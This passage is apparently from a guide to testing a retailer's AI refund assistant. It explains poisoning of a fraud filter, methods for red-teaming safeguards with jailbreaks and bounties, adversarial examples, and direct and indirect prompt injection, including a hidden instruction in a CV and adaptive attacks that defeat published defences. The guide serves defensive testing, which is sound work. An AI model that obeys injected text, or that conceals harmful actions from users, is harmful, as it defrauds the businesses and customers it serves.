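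Inspecting a sample of the data would be unlikely to find so few poisoned documents. If there were 300 among a billion, someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing one. A reviewer of a developer therefore learns more from asking where the data came from, who could add to it and how the developer screens it. The retailer's reviewer can't examine the rented model's training, and has already listed tampering with that training as an exclusion. But the limits outside the model still apply if it has a backdoor, which is another reason to examine them closely.

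Attackers can reach the fraud filter, and may find it easier to poison. Suppose the retailer retrains it every month on recent emails, and labels an email honest unless a clerk marked it as fraud. A fraud ring could send dozens of harmless enquiries that share an unusual phrase, wait for the retraining, and then use the phrase in false claims. The reviewer should find out who can add training examples and who checks the labels. It also helps if the retailer tests each new version of the filter before release on a fixed set of known frauds that outsiders cannot add to.

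## Testing whether users can misuse the system

The reviewer knows from settings and logs which safeguards should stop a dishonest customer. To find out whether they do, testers must act as one and record how far they get. Much of the published work on such tests concerns help with weapons and cyberattacks, which worry the developers of the most capable models. The same methods suit a shop's refund assistant, although a few design choices don't make sense when the attacker wants money.

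### The five steps

In 2025 the AI Security Institute proposed a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It wrote the steps for developers of advanced models, but deployers can follow them too.

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. The Institute suggests turning each rule for users into a requirement for the system. "Customers may not claim refunds on other people's orders" becomes "the safeguards must prevent customers from obtaining refunds on other people's orders".
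2. List the safeguards that will be in place.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient. It can come from red-teaming all the safeguards together or one at a time, from existing sets of test questions, or from automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect the evidence or assess what the developer collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on doing so. The Institute also sees value in letting outsiders criticise this justification.

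The retailer has largely finished steps 1 and 2 with its scope statement, result criteria and grid of safeguards. Testing belongs to step 3.

The process has no pass mark. A developer that follows it chooses its own requirements and decides whether it has met them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. An assurance engagement therefore has to rely on the insurer's thresholds and the reviewer's independent judgement.

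### Writing the harmful requests

Clymer and colleagues work out step 3 in detail for a hypothetical developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. First, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests. The set should cover every stage of the harmful project, in the proportions a real attacker would need. If 80 of 100 requests concern planning but attackers usually get stuck on the practical work, the result will be a poor guide to how much the assistant could help them.

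Testers treat each request as a goal and may rephrase it or split it into parts, because attackers can often get forbidden information by asking an innocent-looking question. Testers succeed if they obtain the information.

Some requests are too dangerous to show to testers. The developer can substitute milder requests, but then has to show that it trained its safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the real requests. Otherwise the test will make the system look weaker than it is, or stronger if the safeguards cover the substitutes better.

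The team that builds the safeguards shouldn't see the requests or know exactly how the experts produce them. Otherwise it may fit the safeguards to the test, perhaps without meaning to.

### Choosing and paying the red team

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They deliberately use a more skilled red team, made up of contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and members of the public who take part in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. If skilled people need weeks to get past the safeguards, novices will probably need longer.

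The contractors receive a flat wage and a bonus that rises with the amount of risk they demonstrate. Bounty participants are paid only for requests they fulfil. None of them should own shares in the developer, because a shareholder gains if the model passes and goes on sale. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated. But Clymer and colleagues also want a varied team, and this practice could remove a tester with an unusual approach who has a poor first month.

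The retailer can pay its testers a bonus for each new way they find to get a refund. Only testers should receive the bonus, because a reviewer who earned more for each failure would have a stake in the conclusion.

### Knowledge, time and effort

Testers need at least the resources that real attackers will have, including internet access, other AI models, a cash budget and any jailbreaks already in circulation. They should also know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers will. If a developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, testers need to read it before they start.

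Each tester logs the time they spend getting past the safeguards and how many requests they fulfil. Plotting requests against time gives a curve for each tester, which is more useful than an average. Suppose a tester spends 12 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then fulfils 30 requests in the next three hours. The average is half an hour per request, but anyone who copies the jailbreak from a forum can skip the first 12 hours. The log should separate time spent finding an attack from time spent using it, and also record the money and computing power used.

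Time for testing before release is limited, so Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue afterwards, with some testers spending months looking for ways to misuse the system. Some outside testing already works this way. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says UK government testers began red-teaming its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 as part of an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to any one launch.

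### Grading answers against the unprotected model

A model can respond to a harmful request without giving much help. Clymer and colleagues therefore grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model gives with its safeguards removed. Without this comparison, a developer might credit the safeguards for a poor answer when the model lacked the knowledge to give a better one.

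The grade also depends on what testers know and how often they can submit answers. Clymer and colleagues consider three arrangements:

- Testers don't know the correct answer and lose heavily for each wrong submission. This is the most realistic arrangement, because a real attacker who acts on bad information wastes time.
- Testers don't know the answer and can submit without penalty, but only once every five minutes. This is their main choice.
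- Testers know the answer beforehand, which makes the task easiest because they can see at once where the model went wrong. The developer has to stop them from simply feeding the answer to the model and asking it to repeat it.

A realistic test setup becomes harder to maintain over time because testers who stay for months see the same questions again and may find answers to the milder substitute questions online.

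A full mark doesn't prove that an answer would help anyone cause harm, because a novice may be unable to follow instructions that an expert grader considers excellent. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research relies heavily on fixed tests, outside raters and red-teaming, and should instead measure how much a system increases people's ability to do harm. This objection is strong for weapons but hardly matters for refund fraud, where the harm is complete once the refund is paid.

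### Testing account bans separately

Clymer and colleagues ban nobody in the main test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend their time opening new ones instead of looking for jailbreaks. Instead, testers are told when they would have been banned and given a time penalty, which preserves their incentive to avoid detection. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and regain access, and this determines the length of the penalty.

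Suppose a tester fulfils ten requests in 20 hours and would have lost three accounts while doing so. If the other team needs six hours to obtain each new account, the adjusted time is 38 hours. Testers can't use stolen identities, so experts have to estimate how much faster a criminal would be.

Patching raises a similar problem, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could complete every request in an afternoon, before the developer's daily update. In the test, the developer therefore applies a patch every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Clymer and colleagues justify this by assuming that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day. That is reasonable for slow laboratory work, but a fraudster benefits from every extra refund in the same night. The retailer should patch at its normal pace during the test, or the test will overstate how hard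 fraud is.

### Which choices overstate or understate the risk

| Choice | Effect on the estimated risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers are more skilled than the expected attackers | Too high | They find weaknesses sooner |
| Testers take requests in any order | Too high | They start with the easiest, but a real project needs particular answers in sequence |
| Wrong submissions cost nothing, or testers know the answers | Too high | Real attackers lose time on bad information |
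| The safeguard team has seen the requests | Too low | The safeguards may fit the test |
| Testers own shares in the developer or are bored | Too low | They try less hard |
| Testers know less about the safeguards than the public will | Too low | They spend time on things that attackers can look up |
| Testers stay within the law | Too low, unless experts adjust for it | They can't buy stolen identities |
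| The team is small and has only a few weeks | Too low | Many more people can attack a released system, for longer |

Clymer and colleagues want to show that the risk is low, so they mostly choose to overstate it. Passing a test that is harder than reality is more convincing. They concede that too much caution can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. So when a system fails, the reviewer should check whether it would still have failed with realistic attackers. The reviewer also can't assume that errors in opposite directions cancel out, since nobody knows how large either one is.

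### Fixed questions, human testers, software and bounties

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of questions | Whether a new version resists known attacks better than the old one | Resistance to attacks that nobody put in the set |
| Human red team | That an attack exists, and how long it took these people to find | That no other attack exists |
| Automated attacks | How success grows with the number of attempts; whether a change reopened a weakness | Resistance to kinds of attack that the software doesn't try |
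| Bug bounty | That someone outside the organisation can succeed under the stated terms | Safety if nobody claims the prize, or anything outside the terms |

Fixed sets of test prompts are easy to rerun, which makes them good for comparing versions. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of a gap like this can come from how the developer chose the prompts. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, OpenAI says it built a fixed set of jailbreaks specifically to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to score worse. To check that Astra could resist more than the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that hadn't supplied any training data.

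A fixed set of test questions also loses value if developers train on it. SecureBio, an organisation that writes tests on biological risks, adds "canary strings" to its questions. These unusual pieces of text make the test easier to spot if it leaks. It also withholds the solutions to some tests and gives developers only summary scores, so they can't work on individual questions.

When an attack partly succeeds, human red teams can improvise a follow-up. The Frontier Model Forum describes this changing interaction between tester and model as a key difference from fixed tests. But the results depend heavily on the testers, and two equally qualified teams may find different weaknesses.

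Software can try far more attacks than people can. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent searching for universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that automated search has since defeated some of the most strongly defended systems.

A report has to give the number of attempts beside any success rate. If an attack works one time in 100 and the attempts are independent, somebody who tries it 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. For Astra, OpenAI reports how often the model resisted every attempt as the number of attempts increased. It ran these tests without classifiers or other outside safeguards, so the results measure only the model's own resistance. The complete system should be harder to attack.

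Bug bounties attract people with skills that a hired team may lack, but their terms are often narrow. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a $25,000 bounty for the first person to get one prompt past all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. It covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, and testing ran from 28 April to 27 July. If nobody had won, that would have been weak evidence about the security of ChatGPT's website, and no evidence about attacks that need a long conversation or several prompts.

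A bounty may also go unclaimed because few people tried to win it. Unlike a hired team, bounty participants may not log their hours, and those who fail have little reason to write a report. Anthropic described one of its classifier systems as having "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". To interpret such a statement, a reader needs to know how many people searched, how skilled they were and how many hours they spent. The size of the prize also matters, because a trick that earns £200 each time is worth more to a fraud ring than a single £500 payment from a retailer. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer even buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price drops to what a novice might pay.

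Most reviews can sensibly start with a fixed set of tests, then have human testers probe whatever looks weak, and then use software to repeat and vary their successful attacks. A bounty is most useful after release, when the hired testers have gone.

### What outside testers have found

The broadest public evidence comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by UK AISI, a British government body. The report says UK AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

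In tests of biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took over 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. This roughly 40-fold increase suggests that better safeguards can make attacks much harder, at least on the first attempt, but it compares only two systems. Both times are for an expert finding an attack; UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer, though a novice who obtained a finished jailbreak could skip most of that work.

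Protection was also uneven:

- Among recent systems, some gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks while others took specialists many hours. UK AISI attributes this mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences.
- Biological misuse was often much better defended than other categories. Even within one category, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.
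- Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were especially hard to protect. Users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off separate monitoring, and the developer can't patch copies it no longer controls.

UK AISI found that more capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The rule of retesting after every change therefore applies even when the new model is more capable.

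The 7-hour figure should not reassure the retailer, because it comes from one of the most heavily defended subjects.

In a later test of cyber misuse, the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model takes several steps by itself. The time is close to the earlier seven hours, but the subject and safeguards were different, so the two figures don't establish a trend. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and the Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. A reviewer in this position should report both the jailbreak and the developer's response, and treat the fix as unconfirmed.

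### Why harmless requests need testing too

The result criteria cover honest claims because an assistant that refuses everyone would pass every misuse test. Refusing legitimate requests also weakens security over time because it tempts managers to relax the fraud filter.

To measure wrongful refusals, testers need two sets of harmless requests. A random sample of ordinary traffic shows how often honest customers are refused. A harder set contains legitimate requests that resemble misuse, such as those from a customer who really has lost two parcels in a month, or who wants a gift sent to another address. The harder set shows which kinds of legitimate request the system wrongly refuses, but its refusal rate will be much higher than in daily use, so testers should report the two rates separately.

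People have to decide which requests are legitimate before they see the assistant's response. It's best to have two people label each request independently and a third settle disagreements. They also need to define refusal. A customer who waits three days for a clerk's unnecessary check hasn't been refused, but may reasonably feel as if they have. In its Astra tests, OpenAI considered excessive or judgmental caveats as well as outright refusals of harmless requests.

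Criterion 5 requires the assistant to settle at least 95 of 100 honest claims correctly, but a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. If the assistant settles exactly 95, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent. If it settles 950 of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 93.5 to 96 per cent. Honest claims are easy to run automatically, so the reviewer has little reason to stop at 100.

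Past messages are a good source for the ordinary sample. To estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden content, OpenAI had it write a new final reply to each of a set of earlier ChatGPT conversations, then used software to label the replies. The same method works for refusals. When OpenAI checked the method on an older model, the estimated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. The retailer could replay 1,000 old emails this way, after replacing the names, addresses and order numbers with invented ones.

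Misuse results and refusal results are useful together only if they come from the same configuration. Otherwise, a retailer could test its assistant against fraud with a strict filter, test its service to honest customers with a relaxed one, and report good results on both, even though no single version of the assistant achieves them. GovAI's technical report similarly calls for false-positive rates on harmless prompts and a separate assessment of each major configuration.

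OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models, and admits that this can inconvenience harmless users. The figure alone doesn't show how many of the extra blocks were correct. For Astra, OpenAI plotted safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reported improvement on both. Reporting both is more informative because a company can always improve one by sacrificing the other.

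The retailer faces the same trade-off. Suppose it receives 2,000 emails a day, including 20 frauds, as before. A stricter filter stops two more frauds, saving at most £400, but turns away another 3 per cent of the honest customers, or about 59 people. The retailer may well decide that the stricter setting isn't worth it.

### The tests for the retail assistant

The retailer's testers need to spend their time checking whether users can commit refund fraud, access other customers' data or use the underlying model for free. The hypothetical plan below uses 25 of the 45 tester-days for this and leaves 20 for testing crafted inputs from outsiders.

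| Subject | Test | What counts as a success for the tester | Tester-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds obtained by tricking the assistant | 40 goals, such as a refund on another person's order or a second refund on one order | The payment simulator records a forbidden refund | 10 |
| False claims of missing parcels | 30 accounts over 90 simulated days, plus a separate test of opening new accounts | A third refund on one account before a clerk takes over | 5 |
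| Other customers' data | 40 goals, such as finding a named person's address | Any detail of an invented customer reaches someone else | 6 |
| Free use as a chatbot | 100 requests unrelated to the shop | An answer at least half as useful as the rented model gives without the retailer's instructions | 2 |
| Honest requests | 1,000 ordinary messages and 100 that resemble fraud | None; testers count wrongful refusals | 2 |

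The criteria forbid strangers from obtaining personal data but don't cover customers with accounts. Before testing starts, the parties should extend that rule to every tester and decide whether it counts as a leak if the assistant merely confirms that a named person is a customer.

The retailer can't remove the developer's safeguards, so it has no fully unprotected model for comparison. It can still switch off its own safeguards one at a time in the test copy. Suppose 30 of the 40 refund attempts succeed when the fraud filter is off and the payment rules are relaxed, 28 succeed with only the filter on, and none succeed with only the payment rules on. The payment rules are providing nearly all the protection, so the retailer should be much more careful about changing them than the filter. The comparison is easier for free use, because the testers can send the same 100 requests directly to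 the rented model and have graders compare the answers without knowing which system produced them.

Leaks are easier to find if each invented customer has a unique name and address, because software can search every outgoing message for those details. Testers should repeat the refund tests with a staff login, since a dishonest clerk could use the staff version to send a friend up to £1,000. In the same days, testers can briefly check whether the system produces abusive content or gives dangerous help, using harmless stand-in questions.

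False claims about parcels probably deserve more attention than jailbreaks. Criterion 3 limits each account to two refunds, or £400, but the number of accounts also matters. If the separate test shows that a new account takes 40 minutes to open and that placing and disputing two orders takes another 20, a fraudster can keep up to £400 of goods for an hour's work without tricking the model. A ring with 50 accounts could take £20,000. Testers can't use stolen cards to open accounts, so the retailer's fraud staff should estimate how much time stolen cards would save. If accounts turn out to be this quick to open and use, stricter checks on new cards and delivery addresses will protect the retailer better than more work on the assistant's instructions.

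## Testing whether crafted inputs can deceive the system

The retailer's testers have 20 of their 45 days left to test crafted inputs. These inputs could deceive both the retailer's fraud filter, which sorts emails into suspicious and ordinary ones, and its assistant, which reads emails and decides what to do about them. Attacks on sorting models have been studied for longer, and their mathematics is clearer.

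### Small changes that alter a classification

Let x be an input to a classifier and f(x) the category that the classifier gives it, such as "fraud" or "honest". An adversarial example is a changed input, x + δ, for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the tester allows. For photographs, a common measure of size is the biggest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, then with ε = 0.03 each pixel can become lighter or darker by up to 3 per cent of the full range, which most people would not notice.

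A simple example shows how such faint changes can matter. Suppose the retailer checks customers' photographs of damaged goods with a model that multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It accepts the claim if the total is above zero. A photograph of an undamaged vase scores −5, so the model rejects it. An attacker then brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.06 and darkens every other pixel by the same amount. This adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.06 = 6 to the total, and the model accepts the claim with a score of 1. Each change is slight, but all 10,000 push the score in the same direction. Modern image models are far more complicated, but attackers can exploit them in much the same way.

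The definition involves comparing the model's two answers with each other, not with the correct answer. Testers therefore start from inputs that the model classifies correctly and assume that the change is too small to alter the correct answer. That assumption is safe for a slightly brighter vase but can fail for a refund request, where a change from £199 to £201 should alter the decision.

### Attacks and certificates

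One of the two ways to measure how well a classifier resists these changes is an attack-based test, in which a program searches for a harmful δ for each test input. The usual method, projected gradient descent, calculates how a change to each pixel would affect the score, takes a small step in the most damaging direction, trims the total change to keep it within the limit, and repeats. The tester reports the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that programs of this kind needed little computation and broke defences for image models far more effectively than any human could. Variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeated defences published at leading conferences.

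A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the answer. A failed search can't establish this, because a better search might still find such a change. The proof for the vase model takes one line. Changing each pixel by at most ε can move the total by at most 100ε, so no change below 0.05 per pixel can lift a score of −5 above zero.

Proofs are much harder for large models. One method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the input with random noise added to each, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and one category wins with probability p above one half, then no change of length less than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified length is 0.5 × 2.33,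 or about 1.16. This covers faint changes across the whole picture, but it does not cover turning one pixel of a colour photograph from black to white, which is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, because each pixel has three colour values.

The two measures give upper and lower bounds on the true answer. Suppose the photo checker classifies 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, an attack changes its answer on 350 of those, and a certificate covers 400 of the rest. Then between 400 and 600 photographs would withstand every change within the limit. The range is 200 wide because there are 200 photographs for which the attack failed but there is no proof that every other change within the limit would fail too.

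### When a small change is the wrong test

A fraudster has no reason to keep the change small. He can photograph a different vase that really is broken, or download a picture of one, instead of adjusting the pixels in a photo of an intact vase. A perfect certificate for ε = 0.03 would not protect the retailer from this. Text also lacks a natural measure of distance. Adding the word "not" to an email can reverse its meaning, and a completely rewritten email can still make the same false claim.

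A better test for a deployed system specifies what the attacker can change and what they must preserve for the attack to be worthwhile, instead of using the perturbation bound ε.

| Model | What the attacker can change | What he has to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Checker for photos of damaged goods | The object, the camera, the whole picture | A picture that supports the claim, and passes if a clerk looks at it |
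| Fraud filter for emails | Wording, length, language, layout | The request for money |
| Malware scanner | File names, structure, any amount of unused code | A program that still runs and does its damage |
| Card-fraud detector | Time, shop, size and number of purchases | Goods worth more than the cost of getting them |

Tests with small changes are still realistic when a clerk also looks at the photograph and would notice obvious tampering. They are also an easy early check, since a model that fails after a barely visible change is unlikely to withstand a larger one.

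The testers can spend four days on the fraud filter. They take 100 fraudulent emails that it catches and rewrite them however they like. An attempt succeeds if the filter lets the email through and a clerk who reads it still recognises the same false claim. Without the second condition, testers could succeed with an email that no longer asks for anything. They should also record how many versions they needed for each success, since a real fraudster may have to send each failed version to the shop.

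### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The assistant has tools for looking up orders and requesting refunds, so deceiving it can make it take those actions, whereas deceiving the fraud filter only gets an email past a check. The main way to deceive the assistant is prompt injection.

In a direct injection, the attacker writes the instructions into his own messages to the system. In an indirect injection, he leaves them somewhere the system will later read, so he doesn't need access to the system himself. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in her CV telling the model to approve her for interview, and the model treats it as an instruction. The courier's message with the hidden line about a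 refund works the same way.

The title of his article refers to SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which somebody types a database command into a web form that asks for, say, a name. If the website pastes the name into a command of its own, the database may run the attacker's command too. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that it never executes the name. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how telephone engineers solved a similar problem. People could control the telephone network by whistling into a phone until a standard adopted in the 1980s moved the network's control signals to a separate channel from the voices.

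Language models have no such separate channel. The model predicts each new token from the retailer's instructions and all the outside text together. Any markers around the email are tokens too, and training the model to prioritize the retailer's instructions creates only a tendency, which unusual wording may overcome. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own.

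According to the *International AI Safety Report*, training methods improved during 2025 and the success rates of prompt injection fell. But some risk will remain, and David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate it.

### Building the injection test

The testers begin by listing every route by which outside text can reach the assistant. SC Media's *What AI validation actually tests*, from a trade publication on computer security, warns that practitioners often test only what users type, although retrieved documents and data from other companies' software can also carry instructions. The retailer's list might look like this:

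| Route | Who can write there |
|---|---|
| Subject and body of an email | Anyone |
| Earlier messages quoted in an email | Anyone, including somebody impersonating the retailer |
| Attachments | Anyone |
| Delivery note on an order | Any customer |
| Courier's tracking updates | The courier, its staff, and anyone who breaks into its systems |
| Help documents that the assistant searches | The retailer's staff |

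Next, they define the forbidden action as an event that software can detect, such as "a refund request for order 1047 reaches the payment software" rather than "the assistant is fooled", which is open to argument. It also helps to record whether anybody would notice the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that users usually see only an agent's final reply, so an attack can cause harm while the reply looks normal. In most of their tests, a program checks whether the agent carried out the harmful action, and a language model scores whether the reply conceals it. A scoring model can make mistakes or be deceived by the same tricks, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

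The testers then place the hostile text inside an ordinary task, so that the assistant has a reason to read it. For example, an invented customer asks when her parcel will arrive and forwards a courier's message that contains the test instruction. The testers run the email with and without the instruction. If the assistant requests a refund both times, the hostile text did not cause the error. They also record whether the assistant answered the customer's question. *AgentCanary* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, similarly requires an agent both to resist the injected text and to complete the user's task.

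Testers should repeat each trial because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that in tests by the American government's AI institute, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had the same independent 57 per cent chance on every try, two tries would have given about 82 per cent. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks nearly always worked and others hardly ever did. Testers should therefore report a rate for each attack as well as the average, because an attacker who finds an effective attack has no reason to use the others.

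For every trial, the log should show both what the model tried to do and what the surrounding software allowed.

| | Software allows the action | Software blocks the action |
|---|---|---|
| Model attempts it | The attack succeeds | The model failed, and a limit prevented the loss |
| Model does not attempt it | The model is the only protection | The model resisted, and a limit stands behind it |

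The injection trials alone can't fill in the bottom row, because software that receives no request has nothing to allow or block. The testers also have to send the forbidden request to the software themselves. They should check whether blocked attempts raise an alert, too. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed requests to a tool can be an early warning.

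### Why a refusal does not show that permissions work

Suppose the assistant searches a shared document store before it replies. The store holds both the public returns policy and a staff manual that explains which refund claims trigger a fraud check. A tester with a customer account asks how many missing parcels she can report before anyone investigates. The assistant says it can't discuss this, and the tester records a pass.

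The search log may show, however, that the software fetched the staff manual and passed it to the model. If so, the retailer's access rule has already failed. Only the model's choice of words kept the manual from the customer, and the next tester may get it by asking for a summary in another language. SC Media describes this as a gap between how a model behaves and what the system permits. It cites no test results for how common the gap is, but the argument doesn't depend on frequency, since one refusal could come from a system that enforces the access rule or from one that doesn't.

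To test the rule itself, the testers sign in as a customer and ask questions that the staff manual answers better than any public document. They ignore the reply and inspect the list of documents the search returned. The system passes only if no staff document appears on the list for any question. The testers repeat this for each level of access, including that of a shop clerk, who should see the fraud manual but not the payroll. They need to verify the accounts' access rights first, because if somebody has given customers staff rights by mistake, the search can follow its rules and still return the wrong documents.

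SC Media suggests a more demanding version that simulates a model cooperating fully with the attacker. Testers replace the language model with a short program that requests every forbidden document, refund and address change in turn. They don't have to find a prompt that deceives the model, and the result is the same on every run. Any request that goes through reveals a weakness, even if the real model has never made it.

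The lookup and mail tools can each work correctly and still leak an address when used together, so the testers should also run whole sequences of requests and check the final effect.

### The Gray Swan and UK AISI competitions

The largest public tests of agents against these attacks have been competitions. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with sponsorship from UK AISI and several leading developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants attacked 22 anonymized models in 44 invented workplaces with simulated tools. They tried to make the agents leak private data, adopt forbidden goals, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. Software judged the entries first, and human experts could decide appeals. The prizes totaled $171,800.

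Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every kind of behaviour tested. The table shows success rates as a percentage of user sessions.

| Goal | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential data | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All goals | 5.7 | 27.1 |

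Indirect attacks worked far better, especially at getting agents to act, which is the retailer's main worry. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so this was not a controlled comparison. But the gap is wide enough that a reviewer who tests only typed messages would probably miss the more serious weakness.

The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attempt broke the rules for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attempts were enough for nearly all behaviours on most models. These rates are high partly because the organisers had selected attacks that had already worked.

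UK AISI also used the selected attacks to measure the weak link between capability and resistance mentioned earlier. It compared the success rate of attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Dziemian and colleagues report on a second competition that covered only indirect attacks and required participants to conceal them. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation with GPQA scores was again weak, at −0.31 (an R² of about 0.10), though with only 13 models this doesn't rule out a stronger link or none at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on GPQA, but attacks succeeded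 on 8.5 per cent of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2. Within the Claude 4.5 family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Moving to a more capable model from the same developer may therefore give some extra protection.

The 27.1 per cent rate for indirect attacks in the first competition is a share of user sessions, while the much lower rates in the second are shares of individual attempts, so comparing them does not show whether agents improved within a year. Counted by attempts, the overall rates are about 3.4 per cent in the first competition and 3.2 per cent in the second, and even these are hard to compare because the tasks, models and rules differed.

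Participants broke even Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate, in 13 of 37 scenarios, and for every model successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and could easily send that many by email. *AgentCanary* similarly points out that moderate success rates add up to a substantial risk as agents handle more interactions.

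The second competition was easier for attackers than the retailer's system in some ways and harder in others. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also asked developers to switch off outside filters, and didn't study attacks that develop over several turns. An attacker who emails the retailer sees less than the participants did and faces a fraud filter, but can adjust his next message after each reply.

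All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages don't describe the models a retailer can rent now. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026 and is a better place to look for a current model. NIST also tests for this weakness. It found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones, and that attackers could get them to send phishing emails and pass on login details. Such results can help a retailer choose between models.

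### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A vendor offers the retailer a filter that, according to its brochure, stops 99 per cent of prompt injections. The figure probably comes from tests on a fixed set of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using methods adjusted to each one. Most of the defences then failed more than 90 per cent of the time. The table shows three that were meant to protect agents against prompt injection.

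| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text as data, separate from the instructions | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Separate filters did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and past the fourth 71 per cent of the time. Many of the successful messages looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

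Another defence, MELON, runs each task twice, the second time without the user's real request. If the agent calls the same tool both times, MELON attributes the call to the outside text. Attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attackers didn't know how MELON worked and 95 per cent when they did. Secrecy gave some protection, but most attacks succeeded even without knowledge of the design. A reviewer who withholds the design from testers will therefore record a lower attack success rate, which may rise once attackers learn how the defence works.

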